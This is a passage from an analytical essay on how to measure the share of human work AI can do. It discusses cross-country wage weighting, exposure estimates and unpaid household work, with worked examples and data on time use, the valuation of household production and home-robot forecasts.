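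"Services" also covers very different jobs, from investment banking to selling phone cards at a bus stop. *Working from Home across Countries* (Gottlieb, Grobovšek and Poschke, 2020) combined labour and household surveys from 57 countries. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks made up 55% of urban workers in rich countries, compared with 22% in low-income countries.

Most of the world's workers have informal jobs, where social security, labour law and workplace rules don't adequately protect them. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* puts the share at 57.8% in 2024. The International Labour Organization expected 2.1 billion people to hold such jobs by 2026, according to eTrade for all. These figures imply a world workforce of about 3.6 billion, so the 155.5 million jobs in the American employer survey are about 4% of the total.

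Informal work is hard to weight by wages because there is often no payroll. Gottlieb and colleagues note that more than half of workers in low-income countries are self-employed, compared with a tenth in rich ones. A farmer's income from selling maize is partly pay for labour and partly a return on land. For the United States, Acemoglu gives self-employed people the same hourly wage as employees in their industry. Doing this in a poor country would probably overstate what a street vendor earns, since the retail employees with recorded wages are more likely to work in proper shops.

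### Adding a second country

Suppose the invented economy of a hundred workers has a poorer neighbour with 400 workers. They work 45 hours a week for $3 an hour, and AI can do 10% of their work. Many of them farm, drive or sell goods by hand. The neighbour has 80% of the combined workforce. Developing countries have the same share of the world's workers, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*.

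The second country adds 18,000 hours a week, of which AI can do 1,800, and $54,000 in wages, of which AI covers $5,400. Joint coverage by hours is:

(1,704 + 1,800) ÷ (3,680 + 18,000) = **16.2%**

And by wages:

(77,190 + 5,400) ÷ (136,700 + 54,000) = **43.3%**

In the first country alone, coverage was 46.3% by hours and 56.5% by wages. Adding the neighbour brings the wage figure below half and widens the gap between the two figures from 10 points to 27, because pay varies much more between these countries than between most jobs within one of them. An average hour of work earns about $37 in the first country, over twelve times as much as in the second.

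The original verdict holds only if the neighbour's wage is no more than about $1.23 an hour. Above that, joint coverage is below 50%.

### Market exchange rates and purchasing power

The $3 wage is converted from local money at the market exchange rate, which depends mostly on goods and investments that cross borders. Things that don't cross borders, such as haircuts, rent and bus rides, tend to be cheap where wages are low, so a dollar changed into local money often buys more than it would in the United States.

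Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the exchange rate at which the same basket of goods would cost the same in both countries. If a basket costs $100 in the first country and the equivalent of $50 in the second, a wage of $3 in the second country buys what $6 buys in the first. At $6 an hour, the second country's wage bill is $108,000, of which AI covers $10,800:

(77,190 + 10,800) ÷ (136,700 + 108,000) = **36.0%**

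| Weight | Second country's share of the total | Joint coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 80% | 16.9% |
| Hours | 83% | 16.2% |
| Wages at purchasing power parity | 44% | 36.0% |
| Wages at market exchange rates | 28% | 43.3% |

The two ways of converting wages give the milestone different meanings. At market rates, coverage is the share of the world's labour spending, in dollars, that goes to work AI can do. That is useful to an AI company estimating how much it could earn, since it has to pay for its chips in dollars too. At purchasing power parity, coverage is closer to the share of workers' purchasing power that they earn from work AI can do. This seems a better measure of value, because a weak local currency doesn't make a haircut worth less to the customer.

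Market exchange rates can also change quickly. If the second country's currency lost 60% of its value while local pay stayed the same, its wage would fall to $1.20 and joint coverage would rise to 50.1%. AI would then count as able to do "most" of the two countries' work, though nobody's job had changed.

Neither conversion gives the poorest workers much weight. According to eTrade for all, nearly 300 million people work for less than $3 a day. Even if they all earned $3 every day of the year, their combined pay would be about $330 billion, or 3% of the American wage bill. Yet there are almost twice as many of them as there are jobs in the American survey.

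### Exposure in rich and poor countries

Nobody has measured coverage for the whole world. The nearest substitutes are estimates of exposure, which measure how much a job overlaps with what AI can do, but exposure is not the same as coverage. *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025) points out that AI may replace an exposed worker, make that worker more productive, or do some of both.

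In the best-known early estimates, published in 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that AI would affect nearly 40% of workers worldwide. The share was 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries.

The ILO's 2025 index covers generative AI and gives lower figures. It sorts exposed occupations into four levels by how easily AI could automate their tasks. *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that about a quarter of the world's workers are in exposed occupations, but only 3.3% are at the highest level. Aix-Marseille University's summary of the index, *Generative AI and Jobs*, gives the exposed share as 11% in low-income countries and 34% in rich ones.

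The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) gives figures for the narrower category of jobs at risk of automation by generative AI.

| Estimate | Poorer countries | Rich countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, workers exposed to AI | 26% | 60% | 2.3 |
| ILO, workers exposed to generative AI | 11% | 34% | 3.1 |
| World Bank, jobs at risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% | 3.2 |

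The World Bank's "poorer countries" include middle-income ones, while the other two figures in that column are for low-income countries only. The estimates for rich countries range from 14% to 60%, mainly because the researchers counted different things, so none of them can be used as a measure of coverage. But the ratio between rich and poor countries is fairly similar across the estimates, from two to just over three.

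The ratio in the invented example is higher, at more than four to one. If AI could do 15% of the second country's work instead of 10%, the ratio would be about three to one, and joint coverage would still be below half, at 20.3% by hours and 44.7% by wages at market rates.

The World Bank's rates imply that roughly half of all the jobs at risk are in poorer countries. Those countries have a lower rate of exposure, but they have about four-fifths of the world's workers.

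### Remote work across countries

Dingel and Neiman also applied their classification of jobs that people can do from home to 85 other countries, using ILO employment figures by occupation. The share of such jobs was over 40% in Sweden and Britain but under 25% in Mexico and Turkey. In countries where income per head is below a third of the American level, the share may be only half of America's. *Robots do not get the coronavirus* fits a line to these results, which implies that the share is about six percentage points higher for each doubling of income per head.

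The result depends heavily on how one classifies farmers. Using Dingel and Neiman's ratings, Gottlieb and colleagues found that 14.7% of workers in low-income countries could work from home, compared with 34.7% in rich ones. When they instead assumed that every farmer could work from home, the figures rose to 64.3% in low-income countries and 37.5% in rich ones. This assumption is reasonable for a study of lockdowns, since many farmers live on their land. But AI couldn't hoe a field through a computer, so in countries with many farmers the ability to work from home is a poor proxy for what AI could do without robots.

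### The same job title with different tasks

Dingel and Neiman warn that their international figures rely on American job descriptions, and that what a job involves probably varies with a country's income. For example, Demombynes and colleagues found that 47% of American agricultural workers in their data were classed as production managers. In low-income countries, the largest groups were subsistence farmers who grow crops and keep animals (31%) and crop labourers (16%). An analyst who applied the American mix of farm jobs to these countries would count a lot of planning and paperwork that hardly anyone there does.

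Detailed occupational codes solve part of this problem by separating farm managers from subsistence farmers. Demombynes and colleagues used 572 categories for this reason. They still expect their estimates for poorer countries to be too high, because people with the same detailed job title may do less sophisticated work there. The ILO's index uses Polish data instead of relying only on American descriptions, but it also gives an occupation the same score in every country.

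Local data can greatly raise or lower estimates of how much work can be done from home. Gottlieb and colleagues studied small household businesses in Indonesian cities. Based on American job descriptions, 77% of managerial occupations can be done from home, but none of the Indonesian businesses run by people classed as managers met the test for working from home. For craft and trade workers, the American figure is 4% and the Indonesian figure is 22%, perhaps because people can sew clothes or prepare food at home.

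Two larger studies used surveys of what workers do. Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2023), in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum*, combined surveys from 42 countries. They found that people in the same occupation do more routine work in developing countries, and less analytical and interpersonal work. The difference was especially large for managers, professionals and technicians, whose work is the least routine in every country. Differences within occupations explained more of the gap between countries than differences in the mix of occupations did.

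The measurements for the poorer countries are partly indirect. In Ghana, for example, 63% of respondents didn't answer the questions about reading at work. Caunedo and colleagues therefore used answers about computers, which nearly everyone gave, to predict the other tasks in those countries.

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, applied the same idea to AI. They started with an American index of how closely AI's abilities match those each occupation needs. They used American workers' answers to link these abilities to 18 survey questions, such as how often people use spreadsheets or do physical work for long periods. They applied the resulting formula to workers' answers in 53 countries and predicted the results for 55 more.

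Average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 standard deviations below the American average when measured with American job descriptions, and 0.8 below when measured with local answers. Differences in computer use explained more of the variation between countries than education or the mix of occupations did. Clerks were the most exposed group at every level of income.

Lewandowski and colleagues also ranked jobs worldwide by exposure and worked out where the top and bottom quarters are.

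| Country group | Share of workers | Share of most exposed quarter | Share of least exposed quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and lower-middle income | 40.2% | 16.7% | 61.8% |
| Upper-middle income | 34.0% | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| High income | 25.9% | 59.1% | 11.9% |

The surveys date from 2011 to 2023 and the index of AI's abilities from 2021, so these results are a better guide to how jobs differ between countries than to what AI can do now. The results also leave out skilled farm workers, because the surveys in many poorer countries covered only cities. Including these workers would probably sharpen the contrast.

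### When people are cheaper than AI

Low pay also affects whether AI passes, because the pass rule compares AI with current workers on cost as well as quality. Suppose AI can do an hour's clerical work for $5. It passes in the first country, where a clerk earns $25 an hour, but fails in the second, where a clerk earns $3. If the price of AI fell to $2, coverage would rise in the second country and stay the same in the first. This comparison has to use market exchange rates, even if the weights use purchasing power parity, because the employer is comparing what it would actually pay for each option.

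The quality requirement can have the opposite effect. A village clinic may have no doctor, only an assistant with a few months of training. AI that gives worse medical advice than a typical American doctor might still give better advice than that assistant.

Some workplaces also lack the electricity or internet access that AI needs. Demombynes and colleagues estimate that about 41% of workers in low-income countries have no electricity, assuming that workplaces are like homes in this respect. The pass rule ignores whether employers have adopted AI, but AI's price should include the cost of a generator or satellite connection. These costs may matter less for jobs AI could take over than for jobs it could improve. A study by the ILO and the World Bank, as reported by Dawn, found that workers at risk of automation in developing countries are often already online, while those whom AI could help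 often lack reliable internet.

### Choosing between a national and a world figure

For most policy questions, a national figure is more useful. Governments set taxes, unemployment benefits and school curricula for their own countries, so they need to know about the local workforce. National data are also better, at least in rich countries, and the figure can be calculated without exchange rates.

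A claim about what "humans" do should count people in every country. Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI does this explicitly by referring to jobs and wages worldwide. American jobs are about 4% of the world's total, so if AI could do most American work but little of the work elsewhere, it would be odd to say that it outperformed humans at most work.

There is little sign that other countries' jobs are quickly coming to resemble American ones as those countries get richer, which weakens the case for treating American data as a preview of work elsewhere. Caunedo and colleagues found that since 2006 the mix of occupations has moved away from routine work by similar amounts in nearly all countries, so the gap between rich and poor countries hasn't closed. Lewandowski and colleagues found some convergence in exposure, but only among 13 high-income countries.

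An estimate based on American jobs and pay should therefore say "in the United States". A world estimate should give coverage by both hours and wages, because the choice between them matters far more across countries than within one. The case for wages is weaker across countries, because pay for the same work differs so much. Purchasing power parity is a better default than market exchange rates for the wage figure, because a currency crisis shouldn't be able to push AI over the threshold. Any world estimate will have a wide margin of error for now, because both large studies that measured tasks country by country left out farmers.

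## Deciding whether unpaid work counts, and how many hours it adds

When a woman grows maize for her family and then cooks it, both tasks are unpaid, but GDP counts only the maize. Wage surveys and national accounts also leave out cleaning, childcare, care of elderly relatives and volunteering, so nearly every figure so far omits them too. Including this unpaid work would roughly double the hours in the American denominator.

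### GDP, work and employment

The System of National Accounts (SNA), the international manual for calculating GDP, sets a "production boundary" that determines what counts as production. The 2008 edition's list of what counts, partly reproduced in CISStat's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, includes goods that households make for themselves, such as home-grown maize, housing that owners provide for themselves, and the services of paid domestic staff. Unpaid cooking, childcare, cleaning, repairs and volunteering all fall outside the boundary, according to the OECD's *Including unpaid household activities*.

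This boundary has some odd results. If two neighbours stop minding their own children and pay each other $300 a week to mind the other's, measured output rises by $600 a week, though the children get no more care than before. But there are practical reasons for the boundary. A home-cooked dinner has no market price, so statisticians would have to estimate one, and the estimates for all unpaid work would be large enough to obscure the booms and recessions that governments use GDP to track. Counting housework as a job would also mean that hardly any adults were classed as unemployed.

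The new edition of the System of National Accounts, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in March 2025, left the boundary for household services unchanged. Draft chapters from the United Nations put unpaid household services in extended accounts, outside the main sequence that produces GDP. *Time-use and economic activity* (2025) criticises this exclusion because new technology often moves tasks from the money economy into the home. For example, people who book their own flights online do work that a travel agent used to do. AI could have the same effect. If someone uses it to prepare a tax return that an accountant would once have prepared, the remaining human work is unpaid, so a measure based on wages misses it.

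Labour statisticians use a wider definition of work. In 2013 the 19th International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets standards for employment surveys, defined work as producing goods or services "for use by others or for own use", as quoted by SabrangIndia. A United Nations paper explains that the same standard narrowed "employment" to work for pay or profit.

| Activity | Counts towards GDP | Work (2013 standard) | Employment (2013 standard) |
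|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking in a restaurant for pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growing maize for one's family | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cooking the maize at home | No | Yes | No |
| Driving a neighbour to hospital for nothing | No | Yes | No |
| Eating the maize | No | No | No |

OpenAI's Charter uses the term "work", as labour statisticians do, but "economically valuable" sounds closer to the language of national accounts, so neither standard settles what the whole phrase includes.

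### Paying someone else to do it

A definition of work as broad as the labour statisticians' needs some way to exclude eating and sleeping. The American economist Margaret Reid proposed one in her 1934 book *Economics of Household Production*. Under her third-person test, an activity is work if you could pay someone else to do it for you. Cooking dinner therefore counts as work, but eating and sleeping don't.

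The 2013 standard applies the same principle to volunteering. United Nations Volunteers' *2026 State of the World's Volunteerism Report* (2025) gives protesting and donating blood as examples of voluntary activities that aren't work, because nobody can do them on another person's behalf.

Reid's test suits a measure of AI well. An activity you couldn't hand to another person, such as getting a haircut, couldn't be handed to a machine either, so including it would only make full coverage impossible. Grocery shopping passes the test, but so do some activities that few people would call work, such as walking the dog and gardening, even if the gardener loves it.

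### Unpaid hours in the United States

The usual way to count unpaid hours is a time-use survey, in which people describe what they did during a day. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 or over during 2025. Each person described the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and the interviewer recorded one main activity at a time. The averages cover every day of the week and include people without jobs.

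The table below is based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. Paid work includes commuting and looking for a job.

| Hours per day, 2025 | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid work** | **3.32** | **3.82** | **2.84** |
| Housework, cooking, repairs and other household activities | 1.99 | 1.58 | 2.38 |
| Shopping and using services | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
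| Caring for people in the household | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Caring for and helping other people | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Volunteering through organisations | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| **All unpaid work** | **3.44** | **2.80** | **4.04** |

American men and women do similar amounts of work in total (6.6 and 6.9 hours a day), but most of men's work is paid and most of women's is unpaid. Unpaid work, including shopping, makes up 51% of all the hours. But the shopping category includes time spent having haircuts and seeing doctors, which fails Reid's test. Without that category, unpaid work falls to 2.75 hours a day, or 45% of the total, and is no longer the majority.

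The 2025 figures also lack diaries for 30 September to 11 November because a government shutdown stopped the interviews. The Bureau can't say how much difference this made.

### What a diary misses

Recording one main activity at a time leaves out the second activity when people do two things at once. If a father cooks while keeping an eye on a toddler, the table counts his time only as cooking. The survey asks separately about looking after children under 13 while doing something else. Adults who live with a child under 13 average 5.1 hours of this a day, including 1.9 hours during leisure and 1.2 hours during household activities.

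Adding all 5.1 hours to the total would count the father's hour in the kitchen twice. Leaving them all out would treat a mother as free when she is watching television but can't leave the house because her children are upstairs. Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024), in guidance for the new SNA, recommend reporting active care and supervisory care separately, in hours as well as money. Separate figures would also help in measuring coverage, since AI with a camera might be able to watch a sleeping baby long before any machine could change a nappy.

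Time on call is even harder to count. The 5.1 hours exclude any time when the parent or all the young children are asleep, so a parent who may have to get up at 3 a.m. is counted only as sleeping, though a night nurse doing the same thing would be at work.

Planning also tends to go unrecorded in time diaries, because people do it in the shower or on the way to work. Women recorded about 11 minutes a day of household organisation and planning, and men about 5, counting only the time when it was their main activity. Planning is among the household tasks AI does best, so a diary probably understates how much unpaid work AI can do. Leaving out supervisory care probably has the opposite effect.

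### Unpaid hours and volunteers worldwide

The most often quoted world total is the International Labour Organization's (ILO) 2018 estimate that people spend 16.4 billion hours a day on unpaid care work. The estimate is based on data from 64 countries, according to UN News' *‘Global care crisis’ set to affect 2.3 billion people*. "Care work" here includes cooking and cleaning, which account for most of the hours, and volunteering, which accounts for about 5%.

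The ILO's regional averages show that women's unpaid hours are much the same in most of the world, while men's vary a good deal.

| Unpaid hours per day | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Americas | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Arab States | 5.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| **World** | **4.4** | **1.4** | **3.2** |

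By these figures, unpaid work is about two-fifths of all hours worked. The data are getting old, but the United Nations' *International Day of Care and Support* page for October 2026 still uses the ratio of 3.2. UN Women's *What is unpaid care work and how does it power the economy* gives a ratio of 2.5. National surveys differ in their dates and in what they count as care, so a gap of this size isn't surprising.

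Volunteering involves far more people than its share of the hours suggests. United Nations Volunteers estimates that 2.1 billion people volunteer each month, or 34.5% of those aged 15 or over. Most of the increase from the 14.9% in the previous edition of its report comes from better surveys, especially in poorer countries, so it isn't evidence that volunteering has grown. About 25% of people help others directly, for example by doing a neighbour's shopping, and 11.7% volunteer through an organisation. Many national surveys cover only volunteering through organisations.

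These are counts of people, so they are a poor measure of hours. Someone who helps a neighbour once in a month counts as much as someone who runs a food bank. In the American survey, volunteering through organisations averages only about seven minutes a day.

### Adding 3,000 hours to the invented economy

Suppose the hundred workers in the invented economy, together with the people they live with, do 3,000 hours of unpaid work a week. That is 0.82 hours for every paid hour, close to the American ratio without shopping. Suppose also that AI can do 10% of it, mostly paperwork, planning and help with homework. Coverage by hours is then:

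(1,704 + 300) ÷ (3,680 + 3,000) = 2,004 ÷ 6,680 = **30.0%**

Without the unpaid hours, coverage was 46.3%. Coverage is below the 50% threshold either way, but it is much further below when unpaid hours are included. If AI still did only 10% of the unpaid work, it would have to do about 83% of the paid hours to reach 50%.

Counting supervisory care would lower coverage again. If parents spend another 1,000 hours a week minding children during time the diaries record as leisure, and AI can do none of this, coverage falls to 26.1%.

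Unpaid work lowers coverage here only because AI is worse at it than at paid work. If household robots let AI do half of the original 3,000 unpaid hours, coverage would be 48.0%, higher than for paid work alone. If AI could do about 55% of those hours, it would cross the threshold without getting any better at paid jobs.

Coverage weighted by wages stays at 56.5% throughout, because an unpaid hour has a wage of zero. Changing that figure requires assigning the unpaid hours a monetary value.

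### Whether to include it

Making dinner takes much the same work whether a restaurant cook or a parent does it. If only the cook's work counts, the denominator grows when families switch to takeaways and shrinks when they go back to cooking, even though people eat just as many dinners. The best argument for counting only paid work is that a sale is evidence of value. A customer who pays $20 for a meal presumably thinks it is worth at least $20, while a parent may spend two hours on a cake that the family would have been just as happy to buy for $5. This is a good reason not to price every unpaid hour like a paid one, but a weaker reason to leave unpaid work out of a total measured in hours, which already ignores how much each paid hour produces.

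Leaving out unpaid work also hides much of what women do. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, American women do 43% of paid hours but 51% of all hours, and the ILO's figures imply 36% and 53% for the world. UN DESA's *Unpaid care work prevents 708 million women from participating* reports that care responsibilities kept 708 million women out of the labour force in 2023, compared with 40 million men. A measure limited to paid work gives no weight to anything these women do. However, a combined figure can hide how much paid work AI can do, since AI may be able to do most of an office clerk's job even if it can't clean a bathroom. Separate figures would avoid this and keep unpaid work just as visible, but only if whoever publishes the paid figure also publishes the unpaid one.

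The main argument for excluding unpaid work is that people who call work "economically valuable" usually mean that it earns money. If OpenAI had meant all useful work, it wouldn't have needed the word "economically". But even the national accounts include some things that are never sold, such as the housing that homeowners provide for themselves and the maize that a family grows and eats. Most unpaid housework also has a paid equivalent whose price anyone can look up.

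Another argument for excluding unpaid work is that people want some care for its own sake. A parent who reads a bedtime story wants to spend time with the child, and having a machine read it would defeat that purpose. A similar problem arises with paid work that buyers value because a human does it, but this kind of care makes up only a small part of unpaid hours. In the American survey, reading to, playing with and talking to children in the household averages about six minutes a day as a main activity, or 3% of unpaid work. Housework, cooking and washing up take 37%, and many people would happily give those up. The share wanted for its own sake is certainly higher than 3%, since some people love cooking and much companionship happens during other activities, but it would have to be very large to justify excluding all unpaid work.

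On balance, "economically valuable" more naturally means paid work, and counting only paid work is a reasonable default when weighting by wages. The case for excluding unpaid work is much weaker when weighting by hours, because analysts usually choose hours to measure human effort, and around half of that effort is unpaid. An analyst who weights by hours should therefore give clearly labeled figures with and without unpaid work.

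## Putting a value on unpaid work and seeing how the threshold moves

Statisticians value unpaid work in several ways, and the highest estimate for the same number of hours can be five times the lowest.

### Four prices for an hour's cooking

Suppose a lawyer who earns $70 an hour spends an hour cooking dinner for a family of four.

| Method | What sets the price | Value of the hour |
|---|---|---|
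| Replacement cost, housekeeper | A housekeeper's wage | $16 |
| Replacement cost, specialist | A cook's wage | $20 |
| Opportunity cost | The lawyer's own wage | $70 |
| Output | Four takeaway meals at $15, minus $20 for ingredients and energy | $40 |

The first method needs only one wage for all work in the home, and assumes that a housekeeper would take as long as the family does. It is used by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP. Bridgman, Craig and Kanal (2022), in *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts*, explain that this wage is the right price if people divide their time so that an extra hour is worth the same at home as in a job. One drawback is that an hour spent on a tax return counts the same as an hour of dusting. Another is that the value of unpaid work rises and falls with housekeepers' pay. In 2020 their pay rose from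 $10.93 to $12.71 an hour, so the value of Americans' unpaid hours rose by about 19%, although the number of hours rose by less than 3%.

Specialists' wages solve the tax-return problem by pricing each task at the pay of someone who does it for a living, but amateurs are often slower. In *Accounting for Household Production*, Landefeld, Fraumeni and Vojtech (2009) point out that most people can make toast as well as a professional chef but can't replace a roof as well as a roofer. They therefore also tried cutting the wage for cooking, cleaning, odd jobs and gardening by a quarter, though they admit the size of the cut is arbitrary. A panel of the US National Research Council recommended this kind of adjusted specialist wage.

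The opportunity-cost method values an hour of cooking at the pay the cook gave up to do it. It is doubtful that anyone on a fixed salary gives up pay to cook, and a retired person has no current wage. The method also makes the same dinner worth more when a lawyer cooks it than when a cleaner does, and it carries any pay gap between men and women into the value of their housework. Valuing the same work differently is a serious fault in a measure of coverage, because AI that can cook the dinner replaces the same work in both homes.

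The output method values the dinner at the price of a similar takeaway, rather than valuing the cook's time. It comes closest to how the national accounts value things that people sell. But a takeaway's price also covers its ovens and its profit, so subtracting the ingredients still leaves more than the value of the labour. The family also might not have bought the dinner at that price, just as people who drive everywhere might take the bus or stay at home if every trip cost as much as a taxi.

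### Household accounts in Britain and the United States

Several countries publish estimates of unpaid work in "satellite accounts", which sit beside GDP without changing it. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) put unpaid household services at £1.7 trillion in 2023, or 61% of GDP. The American figure is much lower. In *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, Bridgman (2026) estimates that in 2024 household production made up 16% of an extended GDP that includes it, or about 19% of ordinary GDP.

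| Account | Year | Main method | Value relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, older version | 2020 | Housekeeper's wage, plus the use of household equipment | 25% |
| United States, new version | 2024 | The same, with less equipment | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 2023 | Mostly market prices for the output | 61% |

The British probably don't do three times as much housework as Americans. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports that unpaid domestic work takes up about 43% of the time that British people aged 15 to 64 spend on work and study. The American diaries give a similar share, 45% of all working hours excluding shopping, though for a wider age range.

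Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the methods. ONS values laundry at a price per wash, and travel at what private transport such as taxis would charge for the same miles. It prices childcare per child, so a parent who minds three children for an hour produces three hours of care. It also starts from all the time that children aged 15 or under spend outside school, nursery or other formal care, including nights. For under-fives, that was 92% of the year in 2019. The American account includes childcare only when it is a person's main activity. Bridgman, Craig and Kanal explain that being on call usually pays less than active care and that nobody knows how large the discount should be.

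Childcare alone can be worth more, relative to GDP, than all the unpaid work in the American account. ONS valued informal childcare at £343 billion in 2010, or 23% of British GDP. Totals can also change substantially after publication. ONS first valued 2014 home production at just over £1 trillion, but its current figure for that year is £1.2 trillion.

The American totals also include more than labour. For 2020, BEA added $3.9 trillion for people's time and $1.4 trillion for the use of their cars, appliances and other durable goods. A measure weighted by wages should include only the first sum.

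### The same American hours at five wages

Landefeld and colleagues used five methods to value the same hours of housework done by Americans in 2004, so the differences between their results come from the method rather than the country. The last column below compares each result with the $6.7 trillion Americans earned from paid labour that year.

| Wage applied to each unpaid hour | Value (trillions) | Relative to GDP | Share of all labour, paid and unpaid |
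|---|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum wage | $1.4 | 12% | 18% |
| Housekeeper | $2.2 | 19% | 25% |
| Specialist, adjusted for quality | $2.4 | 21% | 26% |
| Specialist | $2.9 | 24% | 30% |
| Average for all workers (opportunity cost) | $7.3 | 62% | 52% |

The three replacement-cost estimates are fairly close together, and choosing between them matters much less than choosing between replacement cost and opportunity cost. Suppose AI could do no unpaid work. With unpaid work valued at a housekeeper's wage, AI would have to cover about 67% of paid labour to reach half of the total, and at specialists' wages it would have to cover 71%. At the average wage, AI could not reach half even by doing all paid work, because unpaid work would be worth more than all paid work.

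The choice of method hardly affects measured growth. Whichever wage Landefeld and colleagues used to value household production, GDP plus household production grew by 5.2% or 5.3% a year from 1985 to 2004, before adjusting for inflation. The disagreement over levels therefore matters little to economists who mainly want to track growth, but it matters for a 50% threshold, which depends on the level.

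### What happens to the 56.5%

In the invented economy, the workers and their families do 3,000 hours of unpaid work a week, and AI can do 10% of it. The people in shops, kitchens and cleaning earn $16 an hour, which is a natural stand-in for a housekeeper's wage. At that price the unpaid work is worth $48,000, of which AI covers $4,800:

(77,190 + 4,800) ÷ (136,700 + 48,000) = **44.4%**

The average wage in this economy is about $37. At that price the unpaid work is worth about $111,400, of which AI covers about $11,100:

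(77,190 + 11,100) ÷ (136,700 + 111,400) = **35.6%**

Coverage was 56.5% with paid work alone, but it falls below half at both prices. It does so whenever an unpaid hour is valued above about $7.37, which is less than half of what the cleaners earn.

Valuing unpaid work at specialists' wages changes the result only slightly. The unpaid work that AI can do is mostly paperwork, planning and help with homework, so those 300 hours might be worth the $25 an hour that office staff earn. If the other 2,700 hours stay at $16, coverage rises to 45.2%, because this method gives more weight to the household tasks that AI is good at.

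### A 2021 forecast for household work

The 10% is made up, and the results depend heavily on it. The best-known attempt to estimate the real figure is a study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, which asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much household work machines could take over. The experts came from universities, corporate research and business, and the researchers tried to recruit similar numbers of men and women.

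The experts considered 17 tasks, of which 12 were housework, such as cooking, laundry and shopping, and five were care, such as teaching a child or looking after an adult. For each task they estimated what percentage of the time people then spent on it could be automated in five years and in ten. After seeing the group's answers, along with anonymous explanations from those who had given the highest and lowest estimates, all but eight of the experts changed their own answers.

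The survey ran from September 2020 to June 2021, before ChatGPT existed. On average, the experts expected 27% of the time to be automatable within five years and 39% within ten.

| Share of time automatable | In five years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
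| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| **Average of all 17 tasks** | **27%** | **39%** |

The experts' average ten-year forecast was 44% for housework and 28% for care. The researchers had told them to consider only what was technically feasible, but many explained their low figures for care by saying that society wouldn't accept automation or that it might harm children. The gap therefore partly reflects their expectations about social attitudes.

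The averages weight every task equally, though people spend far more time cooking than mending clothes. Weighting the tasks by value makes little difference. It gives a ten-year figure of about 41%, based on a rough match between the tasks and the services in Bridgman's account, excluding travel.

Disagreement between the experts matters far more. The most pessimistic expected only 9% of the time spent on unpaid work to be automatable in ten years, and the most optimistic expected 72%. British experts averaged 42% and Japanese experts 36%. In Britain men were more optimistic than women, at 46% against 38%, while in Japan men were slightly less optimistic, at 35% against 38%. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men in senior jobs may see little demand for automating housework because they do so little of it themselves. That is plausible, but the sample is small and not random,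 so the differences may not hold for AI experts in general.

Putting the forecasts into the invented economy gives these results:

| Share of unpaid work AI can do | Coverage at $16 an hour | Coverage at $37 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (most pessimistic expert, ten years) | 44.1% | 35.1% |
| 27% (average, five years) | 48.8% | 43.2% |
| 39% (average, ten years) | 51.9% | 48.6% |
| 72% (most optimistic expert, ten years) | 60.5% | 63.4% |

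Under the average ten-year forecast, AI does "most" of the work if an unpaid hour is worth $16 but not if it is worth $37. Under the optimist's forecast, AI covers a larger share of the work at $37 than at $16.

### Home robots in late 2026

The five-year forecast period has ended, and robots seem to be behind the forecast on tasks that involve handling objects. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. But in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the robotics researcher Wai-keung Fung writes that no robot can yet reliably do the laundry from start to finish. Laundry is less predictable than a running track, since a shirt may be inside out or tangled in a towel, and it changes shape when the robot picks it up. This alone doesn't refute the forecast, because a machine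 could save 29% of the time without doing the whole job.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began offering cleaning by humanoid robots to selected applicants for $30 an hour, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). A reporter from MIT Technology Review booked the service without at first saying they were a journalist, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The company blamed overheating in the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping.

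For many tasks, including making beds and folding laundry, these robots copy the movements of a remote human operator. This may save the household an hour, but somebody else is still doing the work, so it doesn't count towards AI's coverage. The company says the robot can vacuum and mop without help.

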